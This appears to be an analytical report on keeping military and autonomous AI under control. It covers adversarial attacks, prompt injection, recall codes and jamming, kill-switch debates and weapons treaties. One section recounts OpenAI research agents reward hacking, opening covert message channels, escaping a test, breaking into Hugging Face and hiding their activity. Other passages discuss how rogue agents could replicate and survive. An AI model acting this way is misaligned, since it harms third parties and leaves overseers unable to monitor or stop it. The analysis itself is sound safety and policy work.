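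DARPA's later programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), addresses that question more directly. Announced in 2025, it aims to build a red team to attack AI in ground and air vehicles close to entering service, using methods such as adversarial patches, data poisoning and stealing a copy of a model. DARPA started it because laboratories had demonstrated many such attacks, but nobody had a good way to assess the risk to systems in operation. Six years after GARD began, the Pentagon therefore still did not claim to know how robust its battlefield AI was.

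European efforts are at an earlier stage. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss, examines how to adapt civilian technology for armed forces. It lists setting up adversarial testing as a task for 2026 and 2027, and an open robustness benchmark as a goal for 2027 to 2029. Fortiss hopes to take part in this work, so it has a reason to stress how much remains to be done.

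### Secrecy, capture and adaptation

Keeping a model secret makes it harder to attack. An enemy without the weights has to develop attacks on a substitute model, and these may work well or hardly at all on the real one. According to Breaking Defense, an enemy who sees enough of a model's inputs and outputs can deduce what it does in between. This may take thousands of queries in a laboratory. On a battlefield, the enemy can watch which vehicles the drones attack and which they ignore, but may lose a vehicle with each observation.

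An enemy can study a model faster by capturing the weapon that carries it. A drone that works without a link must carry its model on board, and some drones crash without exploding. Ukrainian intelligence took apart captured V2U drones in 2025 and published a list of their parts, including the Chinese-made minicomputer that runs the AI. If engineers can copy the weights from it, they can design adversarial patches for that exact model and test them as often as they like, much as the Go researchers tested their attacks on KataGo. Encrypting the weights makes copying harder, but the computer has to decrypt them to use them, so an enemy with time and a good laboratory may still succeed. A model should therefore stay secret longer in a missile that an army fires a few times a year than in a drone that it loses by the thousand.

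Secrecy means that fewer people look for weaknesses before the enemy does. Outsiders found KataGo's blind spot because they could download the program, and its developer could then work on fixing it. A military red team can run the same kind of search on a secret model, but it has fewer people and competes for time with the other testing a weapon needs. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if the model stays secret and the army tests it thoroughly itself.

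Shane Shaneman of Carnegie Mellon University told the 2019 conference that a model should keep changing, because the enemy can work out the weaknesses of a fixed one. Retraining can defeat an adversarial patch that depends on the old weights, and Ukrainian engineers already retrain their models to keep up with new Russian decoys. But Sofia and colleagues point out that armies buy equipment over decades, while the AI inside it may need an update within days or hours. The enemy can change a truck's appearance in an afternoon by repainting it. The Go results also suggest that a model retrained against one trick is still vulnerable to a variation of it.

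### Narrow seekers and general-purpose models

A missile seeker takes in very little information. It may have a camera, an infrared sensor or a radar, and it views the target area for a few seconds. To deceive it, the enemy must put something physical in its view that works at the seeker's distance and angle and on its type of sensor. A pattern printed on cloth may fool a camera but be invisible in infrared. The possible errors are also few, because the seeker can only aim at the wrong thing or at nothing.

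A language model accepts any text, and many models also accept images and sound. In prompt injection, attackers hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. Copying and forwarding leave the words intact, whereas haze can obscure a printed patch. If the model can also send messages or run programs, a successful injection can make it do either.

The published defences have a poor record. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Most of the defences had let almost no attacks through in their original evaluations, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

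Putting a language model on a classified network keeps strangers from typing to it, which is an advantage over a public chatbot. But an intelligence analyst may use it to read captured documents, intercepted messages and enemy social media, all of which the enemy can write to deceive the model. A missile seeker is probably harder to deceive than this model because it accepts fewer inputs, even though both are military.

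Deceiving a system does not necessarily stop it. An enemy can use a decoy tank to make a drone waste its warhead, but a drone that mistakes a school bus for a tank is still flying and armed, and its owner then has more reason than the enemy to stop it.

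## Whether the owner can still call it back

For more than sixty years the United States has kept nuclear missiles that nobody can recall, divert or disarm after launch. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile flies off course, but operational missiles carry no such device.

Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, write that US nuclear missiles were deliberately built without a recall or self-destruct mechanism because people feared that hostile radio signals could disable them in flight. They quote Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, who thought such a mechanism would let someone with the right knowledge "dud" the weapon. They also draw on *Command and Control* by the journalist Eric Schlosser, who writes that the command worried the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the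 missiles in flight.

If these accounts are right, American planners left an off switch out of their missiles so that an enemy could not use it, as the Future of Life Institute expects the designers of autonomous weapons to do. Building one was technically feasible, since missiles carry a destruct mechanism in tests, and it works. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that a safety officer used one to destroy the space shuttle's boosters after the Challenger explosion. But an enemy gains little by spoiling a test, whereas spoiling a retaliatory strike could decide a war.

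Many American nuclear weapons do have another control, the permissive action link, an electronic lock that the United States introduced in the 1960s. The weapon will not arm until somebody enters a code that senior commanders keep, so a crew can hold it without being able to use it. After the crew has entered the code and fired the missile, the lock gives the president no further control. The lock is a less tempting target than a destruct mechanism, because an enemy would probably have to reach the weapon to interfere with the lock but could try to trigger a destruct mechanism by radio from far away.

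The lack of a recall is hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. If either country launched a nuclear weapon by accident or without authority, it had to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it. Frankel searched military and contractors' archives and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of how either country would do this once the weapon was in flight.

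### An abort code for missiles

Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that a country could build a recall system for its missiles that its enemy couldn't use. In his system, satellites, radar or sensors at the silo report every launch to a control centre. The people with authority to order a launch decide whether this one was legitimate. If it wasn't, the centre sends a destruct code to the missile through a satellite, and the missile destroys its warhead if the code matches one in its memory. The centre also tells the threatened country where to look, so that it can see the missile blow up and has no reason to retaliate.

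The code is a random string of 32 ones and zeros. Frankel preferred this to an encrypted order such as "destroy the weapon", because a codebreaker who intercepted an encrypted order might use it to read later ones. Modern ciphers have largely removed that weakness, but a random code is still simpler, and learning one missile's code doesn't help an enemy guess another's.

A 32-bit string has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the missile accepts only n attempts, the chance that an enemy guesses correctly is:

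P = n / 2³²

With 100 attempts, P = 100 / 4,294,967,296, or about 2 in 100 million. If the enemy made 100 attempts against each of 1,000 missiles, all with different codes, the chance of destroying at least one would be about 1 in 43,000. A designer who found that too high could lengthen the code, since each extra bit halves the chance.

The limit on attempts matters because a computer could otherwise broadcast every possible code. Frankel would have the missile listen only briefly, just long enough for the genuine code to get through despite transmission errors. His radio design also limits attempts because it receives only about 160 bits, or five codes, a second. Even if the missile listened throughout a half-hour flight, an enemy could try only about 9,000 codes and would have about a 2 in a million chance of hitting the right one. The enemy would also have to know the frequency and message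 format, both of which the owner could change from time to time.

Frankel calculated that a transmitter on a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, would need no more than 12 watts of power. Most of the cost would come from launching satellites and fitting antennas and receivers to the warheads.

Allen and Levin think the case has become stronger since then because engineers can now secure a radio channel much better. They propose a link that would receive an abort order but transmit nothing. It would work for most of the roughly 30 minutes a land-based missile takes to fly from the United States to Russia, but hot gas around the warhead blocks radio waves for part of the final minute. Their proposal depends on nobody having tampered with the missile's chips.

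### What happens if someone steals the code

The calculation assumes that the enemy has to guess. A spy who copied the code would need only one attempt.

Frankel's first defence is to spread the codes out. A spy at one missile field could steal only the codes kept there, which cover a small part of the arsenal. The danger is greater further up the chain of command, where more codes are kept in one place. Frankel therefore suggested splitting each code into pieces and storing them in different centres, so that a thief would have to break into several. If the system needs only some of the pieces, such as any three of five, losing one centre does not lock the owner out.

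Frankel conceded that none of this reduces the risk to zero. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore proposed a second code that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct mechanism. The mechanism would stay on in peacetime and during a crisis, when an accidental or unauthorised launch is the main worry. If the president made an irreversible decision to attack, the control centre could send the disable code, and a stolen destruct code would then be useless.

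This answers Power's objection, but after sending the disable code, the president cannot recall the missile either. Frankel's last defence against espionage therefore gives up the control that the recall was meant to preserve. It is still better than having no recall, because the owner gives up control only after deciding to attack and would keep it for any unauthorised launch. A rogue officer who stole the disable code could also use it to protect his own launch from recall. Frankel suggested that senior commanders keep the disable code even when they had passed the launch codes down.

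He concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical reason to reject a recall on security grounds. This seems right about the code itself but less convincing about the whole system. Nobody has built such a system, and attackers in the Pentagon's own tests mostly got in through default passwords and poor configuration rather than by breaking ciphers.

Cryptography does not address some other objections. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they were uncomfortable with the idea of a recall, mainly because it would make the missiles more complicated and less reliable. Leaders who knew they could abort might also be quicker to launch, and more frequent launches could leave the world less safe even if the recall worked nearly every time. Frankel thought a recall would give leaders about 20 more minutes to check whether a reported attack was real, but he acknowledged the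 argument that a president could use it to "play chicken" with nuclear weapons.

### What a code cannot do

A secret code prevents an enemy from forging the stop command. If each command also includes the time or a serial number, the enemy cannot record a genuine one and replay it later. But the code does not help the command get through jamming.

Jamming matters less for Frankel's missile than for most weapons. The country in the path of an accidental launch wants the abort to work, so it has good reason not to jam the abort signal. A soldier under attack by a drone would also want its operator to recall it, but he can't tell a recall order from an order to attack, so he jams both.

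Engineers can make a stop command much harder to jam than a video feed because it contains so little data. Suppose an operator takes ten seconds to send a 32-bit code, which is 3.2 bits a second, and spreads it over 10 megahertz. The process gain is about 3.1 million, or 65 dB, compared with 13 dB for the video feed described earlier. In theory, this code would reach a drone 200 metres from a jammer that had cut off its video and steering commands, but a strong enough jammer can overload the receiver, and the drone has to stay synchronised with the transmitter. The operator also has to wait ten seconds, which may be too long if the drone is already diving at the wrong target.

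An army that wants to be able to recall its drones without maintaining a full control link could fit them with a separate receiver for stop commands that works at a very low data rate. The receiver would add expense and weight, and a powerful enough jammer would still block it, so the designer also has to decide what the drone does when it receives no signal.

### Three designs under jamming

A weapon can treat silence as permission to continue or as an order to stop, or it can follow limits that its owner set before launch:

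| Design | How the owner stops it | What a jammer does |
|---|---|---|
| Runs until told to stop | Sends a stop command | Blocks the command, so the weapon carries on |
| Runs only while authorised | Stops sending authorisation | Blocks the authorisation, so the weapon stops |
| Runs within limits of time and area | Sets the limits before launch | Cannot affect a timer, but may interfere with satellite navigation that enforces the area |

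The argument about losing control applies specifically to weapons that run until told to stop. Jamming the radio link doesn't stop such a weapon, and it prevents the owner from stopping it until the jamming ends. Russia's V2U presumably works much this way, if it has a radio at all.

A weapon that runs only while its owner keeps authorising it gives him very reliable control, because he can stop it by doing nothing. But an enemy can also stop it by jamming the owner's signal. How easily the enemy can do this depends on how long the weapon keeps running without a signal. Suppose a drone flies at 30 metres per second towards a vehicle with a portable jammer that covers 300 metres. If the drone runs for 60 seconds without a signal, it reaches the vehicle ten seconds after the jamming starts, but it may also fly another 1.8 kilometres after the owner stops authorising it. If it runs for only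 five seconds, it flies no more than 150 metres after the owner's last message, but the jammer stops it 150 metres short of the vehicle.

Any waiting time short enough to let the owner stop the system quickly also helps the jammer. An army might accept a long wait to protect against small jammers, but a jammer that covered several kilometres would defeat that too.

Limits set before launch avoid this trade-off because they need no link. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and shuts down after 20 minutes cannot travel more than 36 kilometres from its launch point, whatever happens to its radio. The enemy cannot make it stop early by jamming its link, and the owner knows when the danger will end. A limit on where the drone can operate may reduce the area at risk further, but it is less dependable than a timer because jamming may force the drone to rely on cheap motion sensors that drift.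 The owner would therefore have to draw the boundary well away from anything he wanted to protect.

These limits cap the harm but do not prevent it. The drone can still hit the wrong thing inside its area, and if a ceasefire begins one minute after launch, it may attack for another 19 minutes. The limits also work better for short missions, because a patrol boat that stays at sea for a month would need limits so wide that they would offer little protection.

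An owner can combine the two designs. A drone could stop on command and also shut down when a 20-minute timer runs out. Jamming could then block the owner's stop command only until the timer ran out, and the enemy would have no easy way to bring the drone down. This combination is the best answer to the claim that a weapon safe from enemy jamming must also be beyond its owner's control. It would suit most of the small attack drones in Ukraine, whose batteries already limit their flight time.

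The owner still has to choose what happens when the drone stops. If it lands intact, the enemy can copy its model and perhaps reuse its explosives, but if it blows itself up, it may do so above a house.

### The 2014 argument over kill switches

In 2014, people argued publicly about whether to apply the same idea to weapons more ordinary than nuclear missiles. That summer the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and, with it, enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. In Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of internet law, argued that manufacturers should make such weapons possible to disable remotely. He pointed out that iPhone thefts had fallen sharply after Apple gave owners a similar switch.

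Zittrain mainly proposed that a weapon such as a tank or an anti-aircraft missile stop working after a certain date unless satellites sent it a coded signal to renew it. The satellites would do this routinely unless somebody had reported the weapon stolen. He also mentioned another analyst's idea of using GPS to make missiles for Syrian rebels useless outside Syria. The switch could belong to the army that bought the weapon, the government that supplied it or even the UN Security Council.

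He recognised that a switch might fail or, worse, that an enemy might hack it. He noted that tanks start without a key because a crew could lose one in battle. He also worried that governments would export more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later, which would make matters worse if thieves found a way round the switch.

Schneier's *Kill Switches for Weapons* (2014) linked to the proposal without giving an opinion, and most commenters on his blog disliked the proposal. In the most useful reply, a commenter using the name John Schilling pointed out that anyone could buy a GPS jammer for a few hundred dollars, so the supplier had to choose between two failures. If the missile would not fire without GPS, the Syrian government could disable the rebels' missiles with a jammer. If it fired anyway, a terrorist could take one to Newark and use a jammer to hide its location.

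Schilling also objected on practical grounds that a timer needs electricity, while ammunition can sit in a bunker for twenty years with its power off. This is a problem for a missile in storage but not for a drone in flight, which has power for as long as it can do any harm.

Other readers argued that a thief with enough time could remove the switch. The main difference between a captured weapon and a runaway one is that a thief has the chance to modify the captured one. ISIS could take the tanks to a workshop, but nobody can rewire a drone in the air, so a switch that thieves could remove may still work to recall a runaway weapon. One reader noted that the switch would be hard to remove from a weapon that needs a lot of software to run, such as an F-35 fighter, but asked who would buy an aircraft that the Americans could disarm.

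The readers also disagreed about whether permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, were a good model. Clive Robinson said that by some estimates these locks would leave fewer than a third of American nuclear weapons working, but he named no source, so the figure deserves little weight. Another reader gave a better reason for caution. Owners accept the locks because they would much rather a nuclear weapon failed to explode than exploded without permission, but a soldier is more worried that a rifle will fail to fire.

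Arms makers seem to have agreed with the critics of remote kill switches. *High-tech weapons sow fears of chip sabotage* (De Luce, 2011) cites specialists who said there was no evidence that any country had put such switches in non-nuclear weapons. They thought a switch would be expensive and complicated, and that few companies would want to add a weak point to their own product. An enemy who captured the weapon might also discover how the switch worked. A country with secret switches would not advertise them, so the absence of evidence counts for less here than it normally would.

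Most of the objections were to a switch that someone must trigger or keep renewing from a distance. They are weaker against a short timer that the crew sets just before launch, because a foreign supplier has no veto over it and there is no signal for an enemy to fake.

### What American policy requires

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a system's functions. It does not require operators to be able to recall a weapon throughout its flight, and many homing missiles could not meet such a rule.

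The directive instead requires a weapon to stop or consult an operator once it passes the intended time and area. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon cannot consult anyone, so it must end the attack. American policy therefore already favours limits of time and area, at least on paper, but their protection depends on how tightly the commander sets them.

The policy is less clear about a commander who changes his mind. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the directive's definition of an "unintended engagement", which mainly covers damage to people or objects that operators "did not intend to be the targets". A strike on the original target after a failed recall may fall outside that definition, since the operator intended to hit that target at launch.

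These rules may soon change. The directive was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June 2026, the White House ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. This is the directive's first fixed review schedule, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security reported that the update was still pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

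One aim of the update, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. Weakening the testing rule could matter as much as weakening the deactivation rule, because a stop command that hasn't been tested under jamming may not work when needed.

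The stop command is also likely to become more important. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. According to the guidance, people now start each action. It describes future systems in which AI starts the action while people monitor it, and says the force may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical decisions. But a person who only monitors a weapon controls it mainly by being able to stop it, and loses that control if the link fails.

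### What international rules require

Long before AI, international law regulated weapons that nobody could call back. The Hague Convention of 1907 on naval mines forbade countries to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines became harmless within an hour after those who laid them stopped controlling them. It also required torpedoes to become harmless after missing their target.

Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1996, limits how many anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may remain active. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that disables it when an essential part, such as a battery, runs down, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. If an army scattered 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 could remain dangerous after a month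 and up to ten after four months.

A mine is a very simple autonomous weapon, since it attacks whatever sets it off with no further human decision. The countries that wrote the protocol chose to have mines switched off by a timer and a battery that runs down, rather than by a radio command. The timer and battery work even if the army that laid the mines has lost its records or no longer exists. The same approach would work for drones, which operate for much less time and so could have far stricter limits than 30 days.

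Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires the countries bound by it to cancel or suspend any attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Commanders can do that only while they can still send commands to the weapon. The rule gives armies a reason to keep the ability to recall a weapon, but it does not ban weapons that can't be recalled.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, and it does not specify how quickly deactivation must work or whether it must work despite jamming.

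Campaigners hoped for binding rules from the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva in November 2026. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) urged governments to turn this work into a treaty within a year.

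The UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without a binding agreement. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). It chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). The convention under which the talks were held has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

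Proposals from organizations outside government would affect recall in different ways. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. The coalition Stop Killer Robots wants a ban on weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. If control has to continue after launch, that ban would cover a drone with no radio and a 20-minute timer, along with many weapons that armies already use, including some old homing missiles. If setting tight limits before launch is enough, an army could comply without a radio link that the enemy could jam.

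## Containing AI that is not tied to one machine

Shooting down a drone stops it, because it is in one place at a time. A software agent is an AI system that carries out a task by running programs and using other computers. It consists of files, so anyone can copy it to another suitable computer and start a second agent there, which will keep running if the first is shut down.

### Why copies are hard to remove

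If defenders have a 99% chance of finding each copy of a rogue agent, regardless of whether they find the others, their chance of finding all n copies is 0.99ⁿ. This is 37% for 100 copies and 0.7% for 500, and any copy they miss can start copying itself again.

However, most computers could not run a large model. One with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, so running it requires at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An agent could get round this by splitting the model into pieces and running them on many smaller machines. But it would stop working if it lost any piece, so splitting alone makes an agent easier to stop. It becomes harder to stop only if several machines hold each piece. If the model has k pieces, r machines hold each one, and defenders clean a fraction q of the machines at random, the chance that the agent still has every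 piece is about:

P = (1 − q^r)^k

If an agent is split into 20 pieces and defenders clean 90% of the machines, it has practically no chance of surviving when it keeps each piece on three machines. Keeping each piece on 50 machines raises its chance to about 90%, but it then has to control 1,000 machines.

A scattered model is also slow. A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and all 20 pieces have to run in turn to produce each one. If each step between machines takes 50 milliseconds, a plan of 1,000 words takes about 17 minutes. This delay hardly matters to an agent preparing an attack over several weeks, but it's a serious handicap against defenders who are already cutting the agent off.

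### The argument about military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar use the term "military AI cyber agent" for a fully autonomous AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations. They argue that two groups of researchers have overlooked the danger of these agents. People who study loss of control mostly write about a future superintelligence and are vague about how it would do damage, while ethicists of military AI concentrate on physical weapons. Dubber and Lazar think losing control of a drone is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe, because the drone eventually runs out of fuel. A cyber agent needs only computers to keep running, and it can get more of them by breaking into other people's.

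To show that such an agent is feasible, they went through the seven stages of a standard model of a cyber-attack, from gathering information to achieving the attacker's goal. They found AI tools that could do each of the first six stages with little or no help, but AI was weakest at the last, in which the agent decides for itself what to do inside the target. They knew of no fully autonomous agent in use in 2025, but thought the remaining work was mainly to join existing tools together.

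They also give two reasons why a military agent would be more dangerous than a criminal's. States coerce each other by threatening to cut off electricity, fuel and water, so they would probably build the agent to attack those services. A state might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet. This would appeal most to small countries that cannot afford nuclear weapons.

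The dead hand is a better example of the Future of Life Institute's argument than any drone. It has to work when its owner sends no orders, and an enemy who forged the owner's stop command could disarm it. A secret code would protect that command while the leaders were alive, but after their deaths there might be nobody left to send the command.

Dubber and Lazar's case that the agent would spread is weaker. They suggest that the agent might discover that copying itself is useful, or that its designers might build this behavior in. But they warn that an outsider who obtained the weights could rebuild the agent, which gives its owner a good reason to keep copies off other people's computers. Much like human hackers, a military could instead send out small programs that take instructions from its own servers, where the model would run. Shutting down those servers would stop the model's planning,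 although programs already inside a power station could still do harm.

### The escape of OpenAI's agents

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not cause a real loss of control, partly because a system would have to combine several abilities in real-world settings. Systems that showed such abilities in experiments usually failed in basic ways or were caught.

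The report also included a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute measured how well two older models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, could do tasks that an AI would need to do to copy itself without human help. Both models did well at obtaining computing power, but their results on the other tasks were mixed.

Five months after the report, agents run by OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and ran them with weaker safeguards than it uses for its public products.

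OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. But in May, while the research model was still in training, agents began leaving each other messages in an internal service that supplies software packages, and they also used this service to reach the internet. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the staff who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not understand its importance. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another message board and were back on the internet.

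The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, running commands on dozens of its servers and obtaining some private data. They also broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal.

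The main cause was reward hacking, a form of cheating in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers did not intend. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Training had already rewarded some attempts to get round the rules, and the agents had a very large allowance for reasoning, so they kept trying riskier methods.

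The agents could already produce the answers by cheating when they attacked Hugging Face. METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. The agents had read that the scorer also checked how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them no marks.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alarm at OpenAI detected unusual activity, and staff began to stop the test runs. The agents had gained full control of one of OpenAI's computer clusters that same day. OpenAI connected them to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It then quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs.

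The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Not knowing was the more serious failure, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Stopping the agents later might have been harder because they were gaining so much control over OpenAI's own systems.

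Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI, which also asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. But the company had little reason to exaggerate how long it had failed to notice the agents.

### What the incident changes

The Safety Report's judgement that current systems could not combine such abilities in the real world is now out of date. The agents found unknown flaws, hid some of their activity and worked together for days on systems that real companies were using. They did not show that an AI can survive on its own, because in OpenAI's account they sent commands to outside servers while the model itself stayed on OpenAI's machines, where staff could switch it off.

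*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) treats replication and resistance to shutdown as early signs for researchers to track. It also notes that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing a highly autonomous system. This matters for a dead hand because a military could lose control of one without the AI escaping.

OpenAI's agents were hard to contain because they could write software, search for information and plan over several days. A missile seeker can do none of these things. The agents were civilian, general-purpose systems that nobody had designed to survive an enemy's attack, so the difficulty did not come from the military pressure that the Future of Life Institute describes. At least in this case, being general-purpose mattered more than being military or civilian.

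The incident does not show that military agents would be easier to contain. OpenAI had told its agents to attack software and had reduced their safeguards, and a military would probably do both with a cyber agent. A physically isolated network would block the route these agents took, but a cyber weapon eventually has to reach its target's network.

### Do Dubber and Lazar's replies hold?

One objection to Dubber and Lazar is that an autonomous cyber agent would be too fragile to work without people, because language models handle unusual situations badly and an enemy would feed them false information. Dubber and Lazar reply that computer networks are easier to understand than battlefields because the data follows fixed formats. They also point out that WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple malicious programs that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.

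The 2026 evidence supports this reply. OpenAI's agents made many mistakes, such as disrupting each other's work and spending days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist, but they still got into Hugging Face. However, persisting in an attack does not show that they could survive a determined attempt to remove them. WannaCry spread much more slowly after a security researcher registered a web address that the program checked before running.

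Critics also argue that defenders would notice an agent copying itself, because copying a large model produces so much network traffic. Dubber and Lazar cite several data thefts in which companies failed to notice in time that hundreds of gigabytes were leaving their networks. They expect a careful agent to install its full model only on powerful, neglected computers and to leave tiny programs elsewhere.

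OpenAI's late discovery shows that even a leading AI company can miss agents on its own network, but it only partly supports the idea that copies of a model could stay hidden. Commands and messages are much smaller than model weights. A one-terabyte model would be several times larger than many of the stolen datasets, and each full copy would require another transfer of that size. Hugging Face also found the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It therefore seems plausible that an agent could stay hidden for a week, but much less certain that a worldwide network of copies could stay hidden for a year.

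Dubber and Lazar doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny. A country that showed inspectors the secret flaws its weapons rely on would make those flaws useless, and leaked code spreads in a way that nuclear material does not. Their argument is stronger after 2026, because a civilian company's models did much of what they feared. A ban on military cyber agents would leave such models legal, and OpenAI expects other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match them soon.

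These are reasons not to rely on a ban alone, but governments could still agree not to build agents that copy themselves or retaliate without orders. Each would have a selfish reason to comply, because an agent that spreads across the internet could also attack its owner's power grid.

Dubber and Lazar recommend limiting the damage an agent can do as well as hunting for it. Operators of power and water systems would divide their networks into separate parts and keep manual controls, so that an agent in one part could not shut down everything. These measures would also help against criminals and ordinary worms, and they do not depend on finding every copy of the agent.

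### Last-resort options against a rogue AI

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, considers what a government could do if those precautions failed and a dangerous AI had already spread around the world. He chose three measures that one country might be able to take quickly without anyone else's agreement:

- **A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear weapon exploded far above the ground produces a burst of radiation that can damage power grids and electronics.
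- **A global internet shutdown.** This would keep copies of the AI from communicating or reaching new machines.
- **A specialised "tool AI".** This would be a narrower system built to find and destroy the rogue one.

According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), RAND found that none of these is reliable and all could do great harm. A nuclear explosion could provoke nuclear retaliation. Shutting down the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it is made up of so many separate networks, and trying would have devastating economic costs.

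The pulse's strongest effects reach only places with a direct line of sight to the explosion. An explosion 400 kilometres up has a line of sight to about 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering all of it would take at least 34 explosions, even if the areas they reached did not overlap. Some would have to be over other nuclear powers, and equipment inside shielded rooms might still survive.

A shutdown would not delete anything either. Each copy could stay on disk and restart when the network returned, and during the shutdown defenders would lose the connections they use to find copies and distribute repairs. A tool AI would avoid these problems, but it would have to break into the same computers as its target, including computers whose owners had not agreed to it. If it were capable enough to defeat a rogue AI, its owner would also have to keep it contained.

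Governments might not know who was attacking them. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack. Similar uncertainty arose in July, when OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's announcement to realise that its own agents were responsible.

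### The proposal to deter by sabotage

An AI is easier to stop while it still depends on a few large data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to take advantage of this. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly every cognitive task), because it might give the rival complete military dominance. Each state would therefore threaten to sabotage the other's project before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

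Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the methods a state might use, in order of escalation: cyber-attacks, covert damage to power and data cables, missile strikes and, finally, nuclear weapons. He estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. This is his rough judgement, and raising each figure by ten percentage points would increase the result to 39%.

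Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to agree on inspections and limits. Hendrycks and Khoja write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the clearest reason for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without people. They expect this to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would give other states time to respond.

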